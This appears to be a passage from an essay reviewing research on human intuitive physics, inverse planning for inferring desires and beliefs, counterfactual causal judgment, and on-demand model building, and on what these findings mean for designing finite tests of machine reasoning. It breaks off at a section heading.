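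This account also predicts when the error should disappear. If the sphere starts above the grass, it will probably land there whether or not the cannonball hits it, so leaving out the cannonball makes little difference. Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 scenes that varied the sphere's starting position and the cannonball's path. Over all 15, people rated the conjunction 5.9 points lower than the grass alone, as they should. In the four scenes most like those of the original experiment, they rated it 9.0 points higher. The model had one adjustable parameter, s, which fit best at 0.87. Across scenes, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the size of the difference between the two ratings.

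That is an impressive result for such a simple model, with two reservations. Its predictions of the difference were typically off by 13 points, more than the 9-point effect, and people made the conjunction error at some starting positions where the model predicted almost none. So it captures the pattern across scenes better than the exact amounts. More importantly, the researchers got the probabilities on the right-hand side of the equations by asking the same people questions such as how likely the sphere was to land on the grass if there were no cannonball. The equations would work just as well if people had answered those questions with rules of thumb, so the experiment is good evidence that people sometimes ignore the cannonball but much weaker evidence that they simulate the rest.

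Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball scenes. Their explanation would easily extend to the bucket and the backstop, where the shorter question also leaves out an object that matters. It fits the tower less well, because leaving out the red block would change the tower. People would need some other shortcut, such as settling on one weight for the block when the question doesn't mention it.

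*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes how people might decide what to include in a simulation. Its model starts with just a ball and the floor. As the imagined ball falls, the model checks for nearby obstacles and adds them, while its memory of those the ball has passed gradually fades. In one experiment, 220 people predicted where a ball would land and then tried to remember where a particular obstacle had been. The model's predictions of which obstacles they would remember correlated with their memory at 0.87.

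A second experiment compared the just-in-time model with a rival in which people keep only the objects that affect the outcome. People remembered obstacles that the ball would bounce off, even when the bounce made no difference to where it landed. The just-in-time model predicted this (0.84), and the rival predicted the opposite (−0.65). These results count against the objection that simulation would overload memory, at least for otherwise still scenes with one moving object and a few obstacles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model would need more work to explain how people overlook a second moving object, as they do with the cannonball.

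### Mixtures of simulation and rules

Several researchers who defend simulation now accept that people also use rules. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, propose that people use a simple rule, even a biased one, whenever the effort it saves outweighs the loss of accuracy. They apply this to balance beams, where people make systematic mistakes that Davis and Marcus had cited as evidence against the simulation account. *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time* reports signs of both methods in how people predict the path of a bouncing ball. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) likewise suggests that the two need not be competing accounts. In AI research, *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language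 Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) motivates its design with the same trade-off between effort and accuracy.

If people switch between methods, we should be able to find where they do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked 42 students how far they would have to tilt a cup before marbles fell out, for 54 combinations of cup and marbles. The students overestimated angles below about 65 degrees and underestimated larger ones. Simulation had a correlation of 0.89 with their answers below that point, and a simple weighted sum of features such as cup shape and filling height had a correlation of 0.84 above it. A model that switched from simulation to the weighted sum at 68 degrees reached 0.83 over all the cups, compared with 0.77 for simulation alone and 0.73 for the sum alone.

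The switch is less certain than it appears from these figures. The students answered on a slider that ran from 0 to 135 degrees, with its midpoint at 67.5. People who are unsure often choose answers closer to the middle of a scale, which would also produce overestimates for angles below the midpoint and underestimates for angles above it. Li and colleagues also fitted the combined model to all the data at once, so they have not yet shown that it predicts answers for new cups.

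### What a patchwork would mean for tests

If people's expectations about objects are partly a patchwork of rules, the argument against finite tests is somewhat weaker. A rule still applies to an unlimited range of scenarios, but it takes far fewer items to check. Ten kinds of contents, ten containers and ten ways of moving them make 1,000 scenarios, and the closed-container rule gives the same answer for all of them. A tester who varied each feature a few times and added some exceptions, such as a half-open zip or sand in a wicker basket, would have fair evidence about all 1,000. A small sample can't cover towers in the same way, because shifting one block slightly can reverse the answer.

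The saving depends on knowing the rules and where each one stops applying, but nobody has a list of them. The pendulum results also suggest that people can use different methods to answer two questions about the same scene. If so, a tester would have to sample kinds of question as well as kinds of scene.

A test of whether a machine reasons like a person, rather than correctly, would also have to look for human errors, which an ordinary answer key can't detect. A rating of 37% for the grass is reasonable by itself, and so is 45% for the hit and the grass. The error appears only when a tester asks the same system both questions about the same scene and subtracts the first rating from the second. A machine running a complete physics engine would score zero or below on every such pair, apart from sampling noise. People averaged about 7 points above zero on the original cannonball scenes and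 about 6 below it on the wider set that Bass and colleagues used, so the sign of the human average depends on which scenes the tester picks.

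## Inferring wants and beliefs from a walk between food trucks

Folk psychology needs a different generative model from the one for blocks and cannonballs. Suppose a student leaves his office to buy lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. A Korean truck, a Lebanese truck and a Mexican truck sometimes park there, but a spot may stay empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

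Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animation of this walk. On average, participants judged that the walker liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Someone who assumed that people most want whatever they end up walking to would have concluded that he liked Korean food best.

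### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers assume other people plan sensibly, given what they want and believe. A planner is a procedure that takes a map, a goal and the cost of each step, and works out which actions are worth taking. An observer who has one can predict what someone with particular wants and beliefs would do. Bayes' rule then leads from the observed path back to the wants and beliefs, as it does from a fallen mug to the cause:

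P(desire, belief | path) ∝ P(path | desire, belief) × P(desire, belief)

Since people don't always do what is best for them, the planner only makes better actions more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is what the person expects to gain from it minus the effort it takes, and β measures how reliably they choose the one with the highest value. When β is zero they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

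Suppose the student's favourite lunch is worth 6 units to him, his second choice 3 and his last choice 0. Going straight to the Korean truck subtracts nothing from this value, while looking round the corner first subtracts a total of 2, whichever truck he then buys from. Let β be 2. If he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and is sure that the Mexican one is round the corner, the detour is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and the Korean truck 3, so the probability that he takes the detour is exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(6)), or 0.88. When he finds the Lebanese truck there, he is almost certain to turn back, so the whole path also has a probability of about 0.88. If he liked Korean food best, going straight to it would be worth 6 and the detour 4, and the path would have a probability of about 0.02.

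The table gives the probability of the path, in percent, for every ranking and every expectation about the far spot.

| Ranking of the trucks | Expects Mexican | Expects Lebanese | Expects an empty spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 87.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
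| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If all 18 combinations were equally likely beforehand, each one's probability after the walk is its share of the total, 102.9. The two rows with Mexican first add up to 91.9, so the probability that Mexican is his favourite is 89%. The column for expecting the Mexican truck adds up to 91.7, so the probability that he expected to find it is also 89%. With β at 1, these probabilities fall to 57% and 56%, because a less reliable chooser might have taken the detour for no good reason. The inferred belief is false, like Sally's about her marble, but here nobody has told the observer what the student saw or missed.

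The published model lets beliefs come in degrees and follows them step by step. It works out what the student can see from each square, how that changes his beliefs, and what he would then do, so that the probability of a single step is a product of three terms:

P(what he sees | scene) × P(new belief | what he sees, old belief) × P(action | new belief, desire)

### How well it predicts people's judgments

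The 2009 experiments used a simpler version, in which the agent could see everything and observers had to infer only its goal. Sixteen people watched "aliens" cross a maze with three marked goals and rated which one each alien was heading for. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to one of the goals. When an alien went around the wall instead, people took the unused shortcut into account and rated that goal about half as likely as another, even when the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well.

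The best version of inverse planning here allowed the alien to change its goal on the way, and its correlation with people's ratings was 0.97. A rule of thumb, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, reached 0.96. The gap was only slightly larger in a second experiment, where people judged in hindsight what the alien's goal had been earlier (0.95 and 0.91). It was much larger in the third, where 23 people saw an alien make similar detours from several starting points and predicted its route from a new one. A version of inverse planning that allowed for stops along the way reached 0.96, and the rule of thumb only 0.54.

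The version with changing goals did no better than the rule of thumb in that third experiment, so the theory's success depended on using different versions for different tasks. Baker and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that, in each experiment, the version that best matched people's judgments also best explained the aliens' paths, which they assessed without using the judgments. People may likewise have chosen the kind of goal that best explained the paths.

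For the first food-truck experiment, in 2017, Baker and colleagues built 78 scenarios by varying the trucks, the layout, the starting point and the path. They analysed 73, leaving out five in which the student's walk made no sense for a rational agent. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each of the three trucks and how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. This gave 219 average ratings of desires and 219 of beliefs.

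In the second experiment, 176 people online had to infer where the food carts were. They saw only the agent's path, but knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might each be closed. If the agent looked into the north hall, went on to the west one and then came back north to eat, people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan one in the west and the Colombian one in the east. That makes sense if the agent found the Afghan cart closed. Each person judged six possible arrangements of the carts for each of 19 paths, for a total of 114 judgments.

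| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's motion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last model linked movement towards a spot directly to ratings, using weights fitted to people's answers, and did not represent a mind. It did as well as inverse planning for beliefs, so those correlations are not evidence that people infer beliefs with a planner. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fell into two clusters and missed most of the finer variation. A better argument against it is the one from the tower experiments, that one model with few parameters handled all three kinds of question. The cue model needed ten weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second.

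The 73 scenarios also fall into only seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "looks, then turns back". People's ratings of desires hardly changed within a type, and the little variation there was had no detectable relation to the model's predictions. For desires, the experiment is therefore evidence about seven kinds of walk rather than 73. Belief ratings did change with small differences in layout, and the model predicted some of that change.

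### A few ingredients and millions of scenes

All these scenes need only a map, some trucks and a rule for what a person can see from where they stand. Suppose the office and the two parking spots can go in any three of 20 places, which gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 arrangements. The near spot can hold any of the three trucks, and the far spot can hold either of the other two or nothing, which makes 61,560 scenes. If each of ten squares on the map may or may not contain a wall, there are about 63 million scenes, not counting the different paths the student could take. Inverse planning gives an answer for each of them without any new rule.

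A tester could not safely skip most of these scenes just because they look alike. A gap in the building that let the student see the far spot from his office would remove the reason to think he expected the Mexican truck, even if nothing else in the scene changed. Adding new elements to a scene also leads to new behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe adding a window that the student can look through but not climb through. In some layouts, their model would predict that he goes to the window first, even though nobody gave the model a goal of gathering information.

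### What infants and machines expect of agents

Gandhi, Stojnić, Lake and Dillon designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) to test infants and machines on the same videos, using violation of expectation. In eight short videos, a coloured shape moves across a grid and behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. Then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the shape goes to its usual object in the new place, and in the unexpected ending, it goes to the usual place, where the other object now is. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier videos, so an observer who responded only to visual novelty would be more surprised by the expected ending.

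Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, tested 58 infants aged 11 months over video calls, with 47 to 49 of them in each of six tasks. The infants looked longer when the shape went to a different object, though that result only just met the usual standard of significance. They also looked longer when the shape kept to a roundabout route after the obstacle had gone. A smaller first experiment had found both effects. The other four tasks produced no reliable difference:

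- whether a second shape would share the first one's preference
- whether a shape would settle for another object if it couldn't reach its usual one
- whether a shape that had always wandered would start to move efficiently
- whether a shape would fetch a key that it no longer needed

Some of these failures may come from the videos. In the second-shape task, for instance, the new shape appeared only in the expected ending and may have drawn attention because it was new.

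Stojnić and colleagues also tested three neural networks that had been trained on thousands of simpler videos. They measured each network's surprise as its largest error in predicting what came next. One network predicted that the shape would return to the same place, and the other two did not predict a return to either the place or the object. All three predicted that an efficient shape would stay efficient, and this effect was stronger than in the infants. None predicted that a wandering shape would become efficient. The researchers contrast this with the infants, although the infants' result on that task was not significant.

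The researchers calculated how far each network's average surprise was from the infants' across the six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. An imaginary observer who was never surprised came closer, at 0.14. The networks were therefore a poor match, but the infants' average reactions were also weak, which is why the unsurprised observer came so close.

Later systems have scored higher on the benchmark. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) reported that a video transformer matched infants more closely than earlier networks did. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) used a network that represents each frame as a graph of objects and their positions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar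 and colleagues, 2022) presented an inverse planner. The table shows the percentage of the time each system rated the unexpected ending as more surprising, with the original video network included for comparison. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Original video network | Video transformer | Graph network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its preference | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
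| Preference belongs to one agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Goal out of reach | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Moves efficiently | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Uses a key only when needed | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The graph network's scores are odd because it did fairly well at matching preferences to agents, but no better than chance at predicting whether an agent would keep its preference at all. It may have used some other cue in the videos.

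Zhi-Xuan and colleagues helped the inverse planner by giving it the objects' positions directly and tuning its measure of surprise on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues chose not to compare their results with its scores because of this tuning, though their own network also read the layout from data files instead of the picture. A related benchmark, *AGENT* (2021), found a similar trade-off. An inverse planner beat a neural network in almost all conditions, but it needed an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and built-in physics. People also have to write the planner's model of the world by hand, which gets harder as scenes become more realistic. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) aims to build such models from language as situations arise.

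Even a score of 99% doesn't make a system infant-like, because the benchmark's answer key counts surprise as correct in several tasks where the infants showed none. According to *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), most developmental tasks, including false-belief stories like Sally's, are trivial for frontier models when written as text. These results don't settle the matter either, because the text already identifies the agents and objects, which a viewer of the videos has to work out.

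### Three objections

One objection is that inverse planning requires too much computation. Finding the best plan for someone who is unsure of the facts is intractable in general, and an observer would have to do it for many possible wants and beliefs. For the hidden carts, the model made plans for 24 possible situations and for each belief the agent might have started with. Baker and colleagues reply that their theory concerns which answers people reach and leaves open how. People could first infer what the student wants without assuming much about his beliefs, and then infer the beliefs from the wants. Computers can also find good approximate plans for problems with millions of states. This is a fair defence, but it means the experiments show only that people's answers are close to what a planner would produce, not that people run one.

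Another objection is that real people are often irrational. The parameter β allows for some of this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner estimates it separately for each agent, so after eight videos of a shape wandering, it predicts more wandering. But β describes random mistakes, and people also make systematic ones. If the student bought Korean food every day out of habit, an observer with this model would conclude that he loved it. Baker and colleagues answer that the theory describes what observers assume, and that those assumptions could be wrong. They suggest that demonstrations of irrational choice are striking because people expect others to be rational. That is plausible, but their experiment can't test it, because they left out the five scenarios in which rational planning couldn't explain the walk.

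The evidence also comes from a narrow group of people. The participants in the maze experiments and the first food-truck experiment came from MIT's subject pools, and those in the hidden-cart experiment all lived in the United States. Defenders of the model could say that cultures differ in what people want and what they find burdensome, so the prior and the values would change but the planner would not. To test that, researchers would have to measure these differences before predicting the judgments, since a prior chosen afterwards could fit almost anything. Baker and colleagues cite a 2005 cross-cultural study by Barrett, Todd, Miller and Blythe, which reported accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone. If anything, that result favours the cue-based account.

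### Whose planner is it?

In this field, "simulation" can mean running a model of a scene forwards, but it can also refer to simulation theory, the view in the philosophy of mind that we understand other people by using our own mind as the model. On this view, we imagine being in their position, run our own decision-making, and attribute the result to them. Simulation theory's main rival, called the theory theory, says that we apply general knowledge about how minds work, much as we apply knowledge of how trays and mugs behave.

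Inverse planning is a simulation in the first sense and could be one in the second. The planner in the formula might be a theory of how other people choose, or it might be the machinery that the observer uses to plan her own actions. Baker and colleagues leaned towards the theory reading but accepted that their results fit both. One of them, Rebecca Saxe, had argued against simulation theory elsewhere.

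They proposed telling the two apart by measuring how observers plan their own routes and checking whether this predicts how they interpret other people's. For example, if an observer who hates walking uses her own planner, she should infer from the student's detour a very strong desire for Mexican food. If she uses a theory, her answer should depend on how much she thinks other people mind the walk.

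## Judging causes in collisions and in invented sports

In soccer, a defender who deflects a shot into the net has scored an own goal only if the ball was not already on target. Whoever applies the rule has to judge where the ball would have gone without the defender, which nobody saw. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Eye-tracking causality* that people make everyday causal judgments in the same way. If they are right, these judgments require a lot of a generative model, because it has to simulate what would follow from a situation that the observer knows never happened.

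### Taking one ball away

In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for short clips of billiard balls seen from above. In the simplest clips, balls A and B collide, and B then either goes through a gate in the wall or misses it. People judge to what extent A caused B to go through the gate or, if B missed, prevented it from going through.

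The model takes what actually happened and removes A from the scene. Nothing changes for B until the moment when the balls would have collided. From then on, a physics engine carries B forward on its old course. As in the tower model, every run includes some noise, here a turn by a small random angle at each time step. The model then counts the runs that end differently from the real event:

P(A made the difference) = P(outcome without A ≠ actual outcome | what actually happened)

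The probability that the outcome would have happened anyway is 1 minus this number. The random angles follow a bell curve centered on zero. Its standard deviation, θ, is the simulation's only adjustable parameter.

In one clip, B missed the gate after the collision. With A removed and θ at 0.9 degrees, B went through the gate in 572 of 1,000 runs. The probability that A made the difference is therefore 0.572, and the model predicts a rating of about 57 out of 100 for "A prevented B from going through". If the collision had knocked B into the gate instead, the model would predict a rating of about 43 for "A caused B to go through", because B missed in 428 of the same runs. With θ at zero, all the runs would be identical and the predicted rating could only be 0 or 100.

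In a preliminary study, 41 people judged whether B would have gone through without A, and another 41 judged what A had caused or prevented. The two groups' average ratings of 18 clips correlated at 0.96. But the balls moved differently in every clip, so people might have been responding to something about the collisions themselves.

The next experiment, with 82 people, ruled that out by using pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In one pair, A knocked B away from the gate. A brick stood in B's original path in one clip and out of the way in the other, and neither ball touched it. People said that A had prevented B from going through the gate only when the brick was out of the way, because with the brick in its path B would have missed even without A. Other pairs differed only in whether a teleport that could have carried B to the gate was switched on.

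The simulation's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's causal ratings, and people's own answers about what would have happened without A correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.95. The second correlation was 0.99 among people who answered the "what if" questions first and saw the correct answer after each one. It was 0.92 among people who judged causes first, which is probably the better guide to what people do unprompted.

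### Looking where the ball would have gone

Ratings can't show whether people imagine B's path, so the 2017 study recorded eye movements. Three groups of ten people watched 18 clips. The first group judged what A had caused or prevented, and nobody mentioned imaginary outcomes to them. The second judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and the third judged only how close B came to the middle of the gate. Gerstenberg and colleagues counted the eye movements before the collision that landed near the path B would have taken if A had not been there. These made up 23% of eye movements in the first group, 22% in the second and 6% in the third.

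Within that group, the model also tended to fit better the more a person looked along the imaginary path (a correlation of 0.79), though with ten people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. A more basic problem is that these looks came before the collision, when people were predicting where B would go if nothing hit it. They may have used that prediction afterwards to judge the cause. The researchers acknowledge this, and it barely weakens their main claim, because the judgment would still depend on a path that B never took.

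The eye movements are more direct evidence of step-by-step simulation than the tower ratings were. But a ball that nothing hits rolls in a straight line, so people could predict its path by extending the line, without a physics engine. Clips with three balls are a better test because, after one is removed, the other two may still collide. People's "what if" answers for those clips correlated at 0.86 with the simulation, which needed more noise (a θ of 2 degrees) to fit them.

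### When removing the cause changes nothing

Suppose two balls strike a third at the same moment and knock it through the gate, and either would have been enough. Removing one ball changes nothing, yet people hold both responsible. For such cases Gerstenberg and colleagues added further tests to the model. One asks whether a slight shift in a ball's starting position would have changed exactly where or when the target arrived, which shows whether the ball passed force to it. Another asks whether the ball would have made the difference if it had been the only possible cause. The model then adds up the results:

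responsibility = 11.0 + D × (29.0 × W + 25.3 × H + 32.0 × S)

W is the probability from the original test, H is 1 if the ball affected how the outcome came about and 0 if not, and S is the probability that the ball alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. D is the probability that removing the ball would have changed the outcome in any way, including its exact time and place. The researchers estimated the weights from the ratings of 41 people, who saw 32 clips. The table shows the formula's results for five balls, each in a clip where the target went through the gate.

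| Ball | D | W | H | S | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a second ball, which knocks the target in | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 87 |
| The second ball in that chain | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.00 | 46 |
| Strikes the target together with another ball, either being enough | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 |
| Knocks a third ball out of the target's way | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.00 | 32 |
| Hits the target just before another ball would have | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1 | 1.00 | 75 |

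The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 using W alone, 0.82 with H added, and 0.87 with both H and S added. A rival model based on ten visible cues, such as speed and contact, reached 0.77. The psychologist Peter White had proposed cues of this kind as the basis of causal judgment. The most useful cue by far was whether a ball had passed force to the target, which is the same as H.

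People also disagreed, which an answer key wouldn't show. Some gave the ball that cleared the target's way almost no responsibility, while others gave it a great deal. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest this is because some people care more about how an outcome came about, and others about whether it would have happened otherwise.

They agreed almost completely about the ball in the last row, however. Nearly everyone rated it close to the maximum, well above the model's prediction of 75, and gave the ball that arrived too late a zero. Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, and many take it as evidence for process theories, which hold that a cause is whatever passes force or some other physical quantity to its effect. Ignoring every object that made no difference to what happened would fix the model's prediction here by removing the late ball, but it would also remove the brick, and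 people's answers depended on where the brick stood.

The psychologist Phillip Wolff developed a process theory in which people compare the directions of forces. On this account, a fan causes a toy boat to reach a cone if the boat was heading elsewhere and the fan pushed it toward the cone. Wolff later added imaginary forces to cover omissions, such as a failure to act. The matched clips are strong evidence against any account based only on forces the balls actually exchanged, while preemption is evidence against relying on removal alone. David Mandel raised a different objection. In his experiments, people asked how an outcome could have been undone picked events that were necessary for it, but people asked to name the cause picked events that were sufficient. The S term partly addresses this objection, because it uses a counterfactual to define sufficiency.

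The model leaves out expectations about what is normal, although these affect which causes people mention. For example, people blame a forest fire on the match and not on the oxygen in the air. In an interview about the eye-tracking study, *Eye-Tracking Uncovers Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying High Level Human Judgments*, the researchers conceded that if causal judgments depend on "what if" questions, it is surprising that children learn to answer them so late. They suggested that children may simulate hypothetical outcomes long before they can answer questions about them.

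Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg extended the approach from billiard balls to people's decisions in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*. Gerstenberg (2024) writes in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that the approach needs a generative model to start from. The researchers supplied that model in the billiard experiments, but it is often the hardest part to get. According to *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, one problem that any causal explanation has to solve is deciding which variables are relevant. According to the 2021 paper, its model can't determine whether the fall of Lehman Brothers caused the financial crisis, because nobody has a model of the financial system accurate enough to simulate what would have happened without that fall.

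### Writing a new model for each situation

A physics engine for billiard balls has no variable for a gust of wind, and the planner that explained the student's walk between food trucks can't use the news that he is allergic to sesame. People take in such details easily. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that they do it by building a small model for the situation at hand, out of whatever they know that seems relevant, and reasoning inside it:

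P(answer | situation, everything the person knows) ≈ P(answer | small model)

The left side is far too much to compute, and most of what a person knows has no bearing on any one question. To show how a mind might get by with the right side, Wong and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model translates each sentence and question into a line of code. "Kay beat Avery" becomes a condition that every simulated tournament must meet, although nothing yet defines what "beat" means.
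2. The language model writes down relevant background knowledge in plain English, such as that stronger athletes pull harder, and lists which quantities depend on which. It produces eight versions, scores them and keeps the best.
3. It turns this description into a probabilistic program that defines all the terms from the first step.
4. An ordinary inference procedure runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the reported results, and takes its answers from the rest.

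One of these programs modeled a tug-of-war match in which Kay beat Avery but strained a shoulder muscle. The program multiplied Kay's pull by 0.7 in later matches. Suppose that each athlete's strength is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60 and that both always try equally hard. Kay wins the first match in only three of the nine possible pairs of strengths: 50 against 40, 60 against 40, and 60 against 50. The procedure discards the other six. In a rematch, the injured Kay pulls 35, 42 and 42 against Avery's 40, 40 and 50, and so wins only the second of the three cases. Without the injury, Kay would win all three. The real programs also let effort vary, so a surprising result may mean that someone wasn't trying.

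### People and language models on the same tournaments

Wong and colleagues wrote reports of imaginary tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In one, Peyton's team loses three matches in a row, each time with a different partner, which suggests that Peyton is weak. Each report came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in a given match, and the results of future matches. People clicked five times on a scale for each question to show how unsure they were.

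In the first experiment, nearly 80 people read a full explanation of how strength and the other factors decide a match. In the second, 80 others got only an outline and had to fill in the rest. In the third, Wong and colleagues asked 20 people to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their own prediction. One wrote that a canoeist was new to the sport, and another that an athlete's energy drink had just kicked in. Twenty other people then judged nine tournaments, each with one such comment.

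In all three experiments, the programs' answers matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. That standard is less demanding than it may appear, because participants varied a good deal and the margins of error were wide. The same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, did less well overall when it answered by itself, whether directly or after reasoning in writing. The gap was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports work almost identically. Wong and colleagues point out that psychologists have published many similar tug-of-war problems, which may have been in the model's training data. Biathlon showed no clear gap. The gap was widest in the third experiment, where the commentators had added new details.

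The language model's mistakes help explain the difference. When an athlete who had won most matches lost once to a weaker one, the model often rated the two as equal or the weaker one as better. A program considers that loss together with all the other results and can attribute it to a lack of effort, as people seemed to do.

The comparison favoured the programs in one respect, because the system saw hand-written example programs for the other sports, whereas the language model alone got only the instructions and reports that people saw. Some of the programs' advantage may therefore come from the examples. The system also depended heavily on them, and could not handle comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers showed it how to represent before and after. Llama-3.1-70B is far weaker than today's best models. Wong and colleagues expected stronger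 models to do better alone but also to write better programs, and their experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

Close matches also don't prove that people build a new model each time. Someone who had one large model of sport and attended only to the relevant part would give much the same answers. So would someone who simulated only part of a scene in the cannonball experiments. It is harder to doubt that people can bring in considerations that no experimenter listed in advance.

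### What a test of model-building would need

If that ability is part of the human capacity, a test of how well a machine runs one simulator doesn't measure whether it can build one. The food-truck scenes were numerous but countable, because they all came from a fixed set of places, trucks and walls. Nobody can count the possible tournaments, because any sentence might introduce something new, such as a borrowed oar or a quarrel between teammates. A test with a thousand tournaments that depended only on strength and effort would show little about how a system handles the quarrel.

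Wong and colleagues asked strangers for new details, which is one way to find details a tester might not think of. But they kept only nine of the 81 comments they collected, choosing single sentences about one athlete and leaving out general remarks, such as that it was raining. Their third experiment was therefore less open-ended than the original comments.

Testers also need to check that a new detail changes only the estimates it should, which they can do by asking more than one question about it. In the simplified example, Kay's injury cuts the chance of winning the rematch from certainty to one in three. It should not change the estimate of Kay's underlying strength, which averages about 57 with or without the injury. A system that lowered both might have learned only to associate injuries with worse results.

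## Why a finite test cannot certify an unlimited capacity

Linguists faced the problem of endless new cases long before anyone tested machines on imagined scenarios. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that people can understand sentences they have never heard, and that in principle there is no longest sentence they could understand. Because a brain is finite, it can't store a list of all these sentences, so people's knowledge of their language must be a finite set of rules that generates them. This is known as the productivity argument.

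Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* applied it to thought in general in 1988. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, so the mind must build thoughts out of reusable parts. The paper compared this to addition. Everyone has worked out only a limited number of sums, but someone who knows how to add can add any two numbers. Pencil and paper will help that person add longer numbers without teaching them any arithmetic. If they had only memorized a table of sums, a pencil wouldn't help with a sum missing from the table.

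Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind can't be a connectionist network, a web of simple units without symbols built from parts, unless the network merely implements a symbol system. That conclusion looks much weaker now that language models, which descend from such networks, easily handle long new sentences. The argument about tests requires only a more modest claim, that anything able to handle endlessly many cases must use a finite procedure instead of a list.

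### From sentences to scenarios

Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Niyogi extended the idea from sentences to events in *Intuitive Theories as Grammars for Causal Inference* (2007). Tenenbaum and Niyogi had already worked out a small example about illness in *Learning Causal Laws* (2003). Their grammar has three classes of things (behaviours, diseases and symptoms) and two rules: behaviours can cause diseases, and diseases can cause symptoms. It allows smoking to cause bronchitis and bronchitis to cause coughing, but it doesn't allow coughing to cause bronchitis. Because the number of possible diseases is unlimited, these two rules generate infinitely many possible causal networks.

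The grammar also guides what people infer from new facts. Suppose someone notices that factory workers often have chest pain. The grammar rules out a direct link, so they infer that a disease links the work to the pain. It could be a disease they already know about or one nobody has identified yet.

Tenenbaum and Niyogi tested whether people can learn such a grammar by giving 11 participants a set of identical-looking blocks on a screen. The blocks belonged to two classes, and every block in one class lit up every block in the other on contact, but participants weren't told this. Near the end, they watched a new block light up when it touched a familiar one. Their confidence that the new block would also light up when it touched a different block rose from 5.2 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine of the 11 described the blocks in terms of groups, which nobody had done at the start. The experiment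 was small and the rule very simple, but it shows how much someone who already has the right grammar can learn from a single observation.

If we knew that a machine used this grammar, one answer about a new block would let us predict its answers about all the others. But the test is meant to find out whether the machine uses the grammar. Until we know that, each answer is evidence about one scenario, and how far it extends to others depends on what we assume about the machine.

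### A machine with every answer stored

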